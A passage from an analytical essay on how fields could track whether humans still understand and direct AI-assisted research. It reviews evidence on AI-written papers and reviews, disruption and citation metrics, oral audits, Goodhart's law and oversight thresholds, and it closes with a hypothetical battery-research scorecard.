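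This study doesn't refute the one by Hao and colleagues. If 2 per cent of papers use AI, one random pair in 2,500 consists of two AI papers, so the AI papers could be very similar to one another while barely affecting the average. The measure is also insensitive, because almost any two papers have little in common and the average is therefore always close to 1. Its list of scientific terms comes from the titles of Wikipedia pages and their sections, so it may miss ideas too new to have an entry. Together, the two studies make it likely that AI papers cluster and unlikely that chatbots had drastically narrowed these five disciplines by 2025.

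Of 14,484 words that Bekkerman and colleagues tracked, 796 became significantly more common after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish", while plainer words such as "good" became less common. "Delve" was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, as developers updated their models and authors learned to avoid it. Anyone who uses a fixed list of words to track AI writing will therefore undercount it after a year or two.

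### When polished writing stops being a clue

Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used shifts in wording to estimate how much scientific text AI had modified. By September 2024, the share was up to 22 per cent in computer science but no more than 9 per cent in mathematics. These estimates cover whole collections of papers and don't identify which authors used AI.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to identify individual users of large language models. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). They had a large language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They then counted an author as a user from the first preprint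 whose abstract resembled the rewrites.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that after researchers adopted AI, they posted 36 per cent more papers on arXiv than similar non-users, 53 per cent more on bioRxiv and 60 per cent more on SSRN. The gains were largest, at up to 89 per cent, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates do not cleanly isolate the effect of AI. They can date a researcher's adoption of AI only by a paper she posts, so if she became more productive for some other reason, she would also look like a new user.

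Their most important result for human judgment is that more complex writing went with a higher chance of acceptance among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. They scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and the number of syllables in its words, and used acceptance by a journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

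Editors with hundreds of submissions could once treat fluent technical prose as an imperfect sign that the authors had taken care. That sign is now useless or even misleading, which makes submissions harder to assess. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely on the author's reputation and university instead. This would hurt the researchers whom AI has helped to write in English.

The reversal does not prove that using AI produces worse science. Within the AI group, a high complexity score may mean that the model wrote more of the text, and authors with weak results or little time may hand over more of the writing. Reviewers may also mark a paper down because they dislike its style. Either way, readers can infer less about an author's understanding from the prose than they could in 2020.

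### How disruptive is a paper?

Another indicator, the disruption index or CD index, is meant to measure whether new work changes a field's direction. It scores a paper above zero if later authors cite it and largely stop citing earlier work, as they did after James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. A paper scores below zero if later authors also go on citing the work it built on, as they did with the theorems used in Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 method for calculating electronic structure.

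To calculate it, one looks at papers published within, say, five years of the paper in question and counts three groups. *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

disruption index = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

Suppose a new paper builds on an older one, and five later papers cite one or both. Two cite only the new paper, one cites both, and two cite only the older paper. The new paper's disruption index is (2 − 1)/5 = 0.2, which makes it mildly disruptive.

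| | *F* | *B* | *R* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| The database has lost the new paper's reference list | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five more papers cite the older work in passing | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.1 |

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010. Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.62 and Kohn and Sham's scores −0.22. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant, so the average fell because scientists published many more of the less disruptive ones.

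Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that the second row of the table explains the decline. A fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with the maximum score of 1. In a similar database, 97 per cent of papers with this score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of them and found that 93 had references in the original document. Databases had fewer missing references for recent papers, so the average score fell as record-keeping improved. When they removed the papers with a score of 1, the decline in scientific papers' average score almost disappeared.

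They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper made and received. The average score still fell in nearly the same way, even though random citations cannot reflect anyone's judgment about which ideas to abandon. Missing references are common elsewhere too. *Dimensions* (2023), a study of the database of that name, found 13 million publications that had no references because nobody had supplied them.

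The third row of the table illustrates a separate criticism. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) points out that authors now cite more papers than they used to, which increases *R* and pushes the index towards zero. A follow-up, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), adds that self-citation increases *B*. Park and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for longer reference lists, but their adjustment did not address the index's jump to 1 when a paper's reference list is missing.

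Researchers still disagree about whether innovation has become less disruptive. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Park, Leahey and Funk, list 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Many of the studies use similar citation data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. A few use the text of patents, the features of cars or Japanese woodblock prints instead of citations, and also find a decline, though mostly outside science. Wu and colleagues also describe a 2025 reply in which Park and others used their critics' data and statistical model and still found a substantial fall. However, a study of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 found almost no trend after its adjustments. Wu and colleagues object that it excluded papers with fewer than ten references and began after the steepest part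 of the decline.

Disruption may well have fallen somewhat, but the original graphs exaggerate the decline. Even a perfect index would be only indirect evidence of human agency, because a field exercises critical assessment both when it drops an old theory for good reasons and when it tests one and keeps it. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that nobody knows which citations reflect a real intellectual debt, so the amount of noise in the index is also unknown.

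### Attention was scarce before language models

Park and colleagues' data end in 2010, so language models cannot have caused any of the trends in them. This makes the data a useful baseline. Over the decades, scientists cited a less diverse set of papers, cited older work and more of their own, and gave a growing share of citations to the most-cited 1 per cent of papers.

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu offered an explanation with James Evans, who also co-wrote the study of AI papers. They examined about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations. They found that when a field publishes many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, the list of most-cited papers hardly changes, and a new paper has little chance of joining it. They argue that readers faced with too many papers lack the time to recognise unfamiliar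 ideas, so they fall back on well-known work.

If they are right, a field can lose some of its capacity for critical assessment just by growing, even without AI. But fields usually grow as they mature, and researchers in a mature field may keep citing the same papers because its best ideas came early. It is hard to tell from citations whether readers are exhausted or the subject is settled.

So far, authors who write with AI seem to go slightly against the older trend. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting AI, authors were 12 per cent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and slightly less famous. This looks like broader attention, if the authors read what they cited.

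### Who reads the papers?

In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how often authors read the papers they cite. They looked at about 4,300 citations of one well-known physics paper, of which 196 contained an error such as a wrong page number. There were only 45 different errors, and one of them appeared 78 times. Seventy-eight people are unlikely to have made the same slip independently, so most must have copied it from another reference list. From these figures and a model of how copying spreads, they estimated that only about 20 per cent of those who cited the paper had read it.

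This method is clever, but it probably underestimates how often people read what they cite, because someone can read a paper carefully and then copy the reference from a colleague to save typing. It is also a single paper that predates reference-management software. Still, it shows that citations were weak evidence of comprehension long before chatbots could supply them.

A made-up reference is clearer evidence that nobody read the cited paper, because the paper does not exist. However, a model may occasionally have garbled the details of a real one. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that Mathijs de Vaan and colleagues, in their study of preprints, counted only citations they could confirm as real and are studying invented ones separately. Their finding about broader citations therefore leaves out the cases that would look worst.

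Downloads are closer to a measure of reading than citations are, though they don't show whether anyone read past the first page. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv to compare visitors who came from Microsoft's search engine Bing with those from Google. After Bing added an AI chatbot in February 2023, its visitors opened books 26 per cent more often, relative to Google's, and chose slightly newer and less-cited papers. The chatbot may have led people to material they would have missed, or it may have attracted a different kind of person to Bing.

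Peer reviews are a more direct record of critical assessment, because a reviewer has to say what is wrong with a paper. In 2024 Weixin Liang and others estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, and among reviewers who were less likely to reply to the authors. In late 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had fully generated about a fifth of the reviews for another large conference.

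Some of these reviewers may have read the paper, reached a judgment and asked a chatbot to put their notes into good English. The pattern around deadlines suggests that others skipped some of the reading. An editor could check by asking a random sample of reviewers a follow-up question about the paper's weakest step.

AI writing in dissertations, the subject of a 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, is relevant to capability retention because a dissertation is supposed to show that a new researcher can work independently. If the wording looks machine-made, the student may have had a model do the analysis, or she may have done the work herself and had a model correct her prose. Universities have an unusual opportunity to distinguish the two, because doctoral students usually defend their work in person. They could compare the amount of AI wording in each dissertation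 with how well the student answered questions.

### More papers than anyone can judge

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the limit as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". October set another record, with 42,152 submissions, *Times Higher Education* reported in November in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

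October is a day longer than September, which accounts for most of that increase. The daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent, compared with an average of about 3 per cent a month over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to show whether the cap is working. The cap can affect only people who would otherwise submit three or more papers a month, and a team can get round it by taking turns to submit.

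These numbers are good evidence that the demands on readers are growing, which threatens critical assessment unless the number of competent readers grows as fast. They are weaker evidence that AI is responsible, since more people may be doing research or posting it early. The cap also makes future counts harder to use, because a researcher with four finished papers may merge them, wait or post them elsewhere.

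Suppose number theorists cite the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 5,000 papers over the next few years. Within months, analysts could see from a citation database which subjects had gained or lost attention, and perhaps that authors had stopped citing earlier partial results. The proof might get a high disruption score. But the records would be the same whether a hundred specialists could explain its arithmetic or none could. Analysts can use publication records to detect changes in attention and diversity well, once they have accounted for missing references and journals' standard phrases. The records are poor evidence of comprehension, because an author can cite, extend and fluently summarise a result without being able to explain it.

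## Which indicators can be trusted, and what would a usable set look like?

Publication records cover whole disciplines but show little about how well people understand the research. Oral examinations show much more, but only about one piece of work at a time. A field that wants to track whether humans understand and direct its research therefore needs several indicators and criteria for choosing them.

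### Ten indicators and five questions

Five questions matter most when choosing an indicator:

- **Target:** Does it track understanding or direction, or only how much people use AI?
- **Access:** Can people outside the laboratory or company observe it?
- **Baseline:** Do figures exist from before AI did much of the work?
- **Gaming:** How hard is it to raise the score without improving anything else?
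- **Warning:** Does it change early enough for people to act?

The table scores ten indicators on each question, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The scores are rough judgments, and a reasonable person could change many of them by a point.

| Indicator | Target | Access | Baseline | Gaming | Warning | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral examination of the people responsible | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Follow-up questions expose shallow knowledge, but examiners need cooperation |
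| Share of sampled findings that people can explain | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | It works for any published result, but examiners may ask the wrong people |
| Share of sampled results that people can repeat without AI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | It measures what people can do, but volunteers may be better than average |
| Researchers' choices with and without an AI's ranking | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | The test has a built-in comparison, but only the laboratory can run it |
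| Digestion time | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | It needs only two dates, but a shallow explanation stops the clock |
| Defects that escape review | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Real failures are convincing evidence, but they come late |
| Review comments per thousand lines | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Public records go back years, but an AI can write the comments |
| Citations and other publication records | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | They track attention, but authors can cite what they haven't read |
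| Share of work that AI leads | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | People may understand all of that work or none of it |
| Human sign-off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | People can sign without reading |

Adding up each row would be a mistake, because an indicator that doesn't measure what it is meant to is of little use, however easy it is to collect. Review comments and oral examinations would tie at seven points, although oral examinations measure understanding directly and review comments measure something that may or may not accompany it.

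The row on defects comes from Chan and colleagues, who propose that companies record what proportion of AI-generated code and analysis is defective, and compare work that received more oversight with work that received less. They expect this to take the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend.

Sign-off is the least trustworthy indicator, although many rules rely on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which agents ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. It also cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

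The indicators with the best baselines are among the worst at tracking understanding. Examining random samples of scientists would track it better, but nobody did this before AI arrived. Examiners could partly make up for the missing baseline by testing people on older findings, but people forget, so a poor result might have nothing to do with AI. They could also compare groups that gained access to AI at different times, as researchers did with Korean Go players. A field that starts measuring now will have a better baseline than one that waits.

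### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. His observation is now better known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four ways this can happen, using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant.

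Suppose a company rewards teams for writing more code review comments. Comments only partly reflect understanding, so the top team may just be the most talkative. The relationship may also break down at extremes. Four comments per thousand lines may indicate closer reading than two, but forty may indicate that the code is a mess. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that changing a proxy may do nothing for the goal, and a quota for comments is a less reliable way to get careful reading than careful reading is to get comments. Finally, reviewers can cheat by having a chatbot write the comments.

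El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how the mismatch between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large mismatches are less rare. If a field rewarded published explanations of AI proofs, the weak form would be specialists publishing explanations that nobody learns from. In the strong form, they would abandon the one proof that matters because they could explain ten easy ones in the same time.

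Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, conclude that publication and citation counts have already stopped being good measures of success. They analysed more than 120 million papers and found that author lists and reference lists had grown longer, papers had become shorter, and self-citation had increased. This inflation makes the counts hard to interpret, but the data don't show that scientists caused it on purpose. Larger projects, for instance, need more authors.

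Oral examinations are harder to game because the easiest way to prepare for one is usually to learn the work. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to improve understanding for this reason. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked them more carefully.

This works only if the questions are unpredictable, because a team can memorise answers to a fixed set of ten. If auditors instead draw ten at random from a hundred, a team that has rehearsed sixty has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of having prepared for all ten. Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors depart from their agenda when an answer sounds rehearsed, and look for records made during the work that support the team's answers.

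Routine checks can lose their value even when nobody intends to cheat. If software asks a researcher to state her reasons each time she accepts an AI's proposal, after a month she may be pasting in the same sentence. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that human oversight requires a minimum of understanding, call this "ritualization". They suggest asking less often and tailoring the question to each case, so that a stock answer won't fit.

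### Specialization and averages

A field can keep all its methods even when the average researcher knows half as many as before. Suppose fifty researchers use a hundred methods, and each researcher knows twenty of them. If the knowledge is evenly spread, ten people know each method. Ten years later, each researcher knows only ten methods, and if the knowledge is still evenly spread, five people know each one. The field has less protection against retirements, but the loss of understanding is less serious than it looks from the average alone.

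Heidari and Mohseni note that science has usually coped with growth this way. But the same average could hide thirty methods that nobody knows any more, so a field should also report coverage, meaning the share of methods that somebody knows.

An average can also hide a single important gap. Suppose people can explain 95 of a field's 100 main results, but 60 of those 95 depend on one of the five that nobody can explain. The headline figure is 95 per cent, but people can explain only 35 per cent of the results without relying on one that nobody can explain. This is a good reason for the rule in comprehension audits that one critical gap fails a team, however well it answers everything else.

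### Does understanding with an AI's help count?

Few would dispute that a student who learns a proof from a chatbot and can later defend it alone understands it. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding this way. It is harder to judge whether a researcher understands a result if they can explain it only with the AI's help.

The argument for counting an AI-assisted researcher's understanding is that scientists have always thought with tools. A physicist can understand her data even if she needs software to plot it. If AI becomes as dependable as electricity, testing researchers without AI would measure their performance in a situation that may rarely arise. An assisted researcher might also contest claims she could not contest alone, for example by having the AI search for counterexamples in a neighbouring field.

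The counterargument is that people need a way to check the AI itself. If the system that made an error also supplies the explanation, a researcher who depends on it will probably repeat the error. AI help can also leave people worse off once it ends, as in the trials Liu reports. One trial gave people five reading-comprehension questions with help and three without, to test whether the harm already found in mathematics extended to reading.

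Assistance also does not always improve understanding while it lasts. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered four questions about pieces of code. They got all four right 50 per cent of the time after working with AI and 58 per cent of the time after working without it, and the researchers found no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers also measured mental load by timing participants' reactions to a signal. Participants reacted 11 per cent more slowly with AI, and were still slower during the quiz, when they no longer had it. Their own reports did not reveal the extra load, which is another reason not to rely on surveys.

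Which argument is stronger depends on what the score is for. Examiners should let people use their usual tools if the aim is to measure what a field can ordinarily achieve, but test them without AI if the aim is to learn whether they could catch its mistakes. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that independence doesn't require a ban on tools, but that people must still be able to reason when the AI is unavailable, slow or disputed.

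A field could publish the share of sampled findings its researchers can explain with AI and the share they can explain without it. If the scores are 90 and 50 per cent, the second is the better measure of human understanding, and the 40-point gap measures dependence on AI. A further test could give researchers an AI that is wrong a tenth of the time and record how often they notice.

Heidari and Mohseni disclose in their own paper that the wording of their definition of collective human understanding originated in suggestions from Claude, and that Claude used Mohseni's outline to draft the section on verified and understood findings. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can defend every claim without Claude. Readers can't tell from the text whether they can, but a seminar audience could find out by questioning them for an hour.

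### Is there a minimum level of understanding?

Lin and colleagues propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding a person in a given job needs to oversee an AI. The person must be able to check more than whether the AI's output is plausible, rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. They argue that oversight below this threshold is empty, because the person still approves the AI's actions but could not govern them if something went wrong.

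They also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. While the AI works well, it makes up for what its users have forgotten, so nobody notices the loss. When something unusual happens, people have to work out which assumption failed, and they can't if they have forgotten too much. A more reliable AI may make this worse, because its users get less practice.

This explains why a failure could come as a surprise, but not why ability would drop suddenly. Suppose a team faces one emergency a year, and its chance of handling it falls steadily from 90 per cent in the first year to 50 per cent in the fifth. The team has about an even chance of getting through the first three years without a failure. The first failure will look like a sudden collapse, even though the decline was gradual. The difference matters because a gradual decline has no obvious point at which to set a threshold.

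Lin and colleagues give no number for the threshold and report no test of whether it exists, but they describe what it would involve in particular jobs. For example, a software engineer should be able to diagnose a planted bug without help, and a doctor should be able to list the possible diagnoses and spot contradictions in a patient's notes. A list of tasks like this is more useful than a universal pass mark. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* similarly holds that how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why.

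Bodkin and colleagues object that metrics of AI automation have no defined value at which the risk becomes excessive. They admit that their own indicators, such as review comments, have the same problem. Their solution is the audit, which ends in a pass or a failure with fixed consequences. This gives a company a clear rule for each piece of work, but it doesn't establish how many failures across the company are too many, such as whether 3 failures in 22 audits should cause concern. Nobody has yet shown that teams that pass make fewer dangerous mistakes than teams that fail.

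A precise threshold can also fail to track the danger that prompted it. Bodkin and colleagues quote a participant in a survey of 25 AI researchers about limits on automated research, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that danger. Still, regulators already require nuclear operators and pilots to pass examinations, so society evidently doesn't wait for a perfect threshold before setting one. Those pass marks don't transfer to AI, because nuclear operators and pilots work with systems that engineers understand well.

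No evidence supports any threshold proposed so far for human understanding of AI-produced research. Researchers could look for one by testing many teams' understanding, planting errors in their systems and comparing how many each team finds. If the teams are divided into quarters from the highest test scores to the lowest, and the quarters find 90, 88, 85 and 40 per cent of the errors, there is a threshold near the bottom. If they find 90, 75, 60 and 45 per cent, there is no threshold, and people have to decide how much risk they will accept.

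Until someone does this, a field can commit in advance to investigating any fall larger than the margin of error. Heidari and Mohseni let each field decide how large a gap between verified and understood findings it will tolerate. Barrett and colleagues add that the standard should rise with the stakes, since an aircraft needs far more rigorous justification than an everyday product.

### Labels, dependence and priorities

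Fields can also keep track of individual findings. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for this:

1. A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
3. Funders pay for the work of understanding such findings, and institutions give credit for it.
4. This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect human direction of science.

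The first rule is easier to enforce than a rule about how authors use AI, because questioning can reveal when someone falsely claims to understand a result. The label would be more useful if it included a name and a date, like the entries in the registry of understanding suggested earlier for mathematics.

Mathematicians already follow something like the second rule. For decades they have written "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" at the top of theorems that depended on it. Volunteers verified the AI proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, so those theorems no longer rest on an assumption, but mathematicians could still state that the theorems rely on a result nobody can yet fully explain.

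Dependence is hard to trace because it spreads. If 20 papers rely on a finding and 10 more rely on each of those, up to 200 papers depend on it indirectly, and their authors may not know. Heidari and Mohseni suggest making the declarations machine-readable so that software could follow the chain. They also propose that authors separate the core references, which they have read and understood, from those they only skimmed, which would help the software identify the citations that matter. People would still have to judge whether a declaration is true, because software can only confirm that it is complete.

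Heidari and Mohseni do not rank the three grounds for priority or consider how long each finding would take to understand. Suppose 200 papers depend on one finding that would take 1,000 hours to explain, and 40 depend on another that would take 20. Explaining the second would improve two papers per hour, ten times as many as explaining the first. A field would sensibly start with the second, unless an error in the first could kill someone.

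### One field over two years

In this hypothetical example, with invented figures, a field that studies battery materials begins to use AI heavily. Each year it tests researchers on 200 randomly chosen findings that have passed an independent check. It also pays a new random sample of researchers to repeat the same 50 older results without AI, with a limit of 500 hours each, and asks 50 project leaders why they chose their projects.

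| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 score (year 1 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New findings | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Share of new findings independently checked | 60% | 85% | 142 |
| Checked findings that people explained without AI | 140 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 71 |
| Older results that people repeated without AI | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 67 |
| Project choices that leaders defended without AI | 45 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 98 |
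| The ten most relied-on findings that people can explain | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90 |
| **Composite (average of the six scores)** | | | **111** |

The composite score rises by 11 per cent because gains in output and checking outweigh a large fall in what people can explain and repeat. A minister who saw only the composite would miss that fall. If unaided explanation and repetition each counted three times as much as the other rows, the composite would fall to 94. Calculation can't settle which weights are right, because that depends on what people value.

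The separate rows are more informative, but they also need careful interpretation. The number of checked findings that people could explain roughly doubled, from about 420 of 600 in the first year to about 850 of 1,700 in the second, which might please someone who wants people to know more about batteries. But the number that nobody could explain rose from about 180 to about 850, which would alarm someone worried about undetected errors.

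The repetition row is evidence against the optimistic reading, because the older results were the same in both years, so the fall can't be due to harder science. It could still be partly chance, since with only 50 results the 20-point fall has a margin of error of about 19 points. The margin for the fall in explanation is about 9 points. The field should investigate both falls, but wait for another year's figures before concluding that its researchers have lost skill.

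These six rows, kept separate, are close to a usable set. Other fields would adapt them. Mathematicians might ask people to rebuild and extend a proof instead of repeating an experiment, and an AI company would use comprehension audits and test how much its researchers' choices change in response to an AI's ranking. Indicators that are easy to collect, such as review comments and topic diversity, would help examiners decide where to look but would not count toward the scores.

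Running the full set could take about 19 people a year. The 200 examinations take 45 hours each, or 9,000 hours in total, and the 50 repetitions could take another 25,000. A small field could use smaller samples or run the repetitions every third year, but it would then notice a decline later.

The last row needs no sampling, and in this example it is the most urgent. If 400 of the second year's findings rely on the one major result that nobody can explain, the field should label that result, trace what depends on it, and pay people to understand it before they turn to the other 849.
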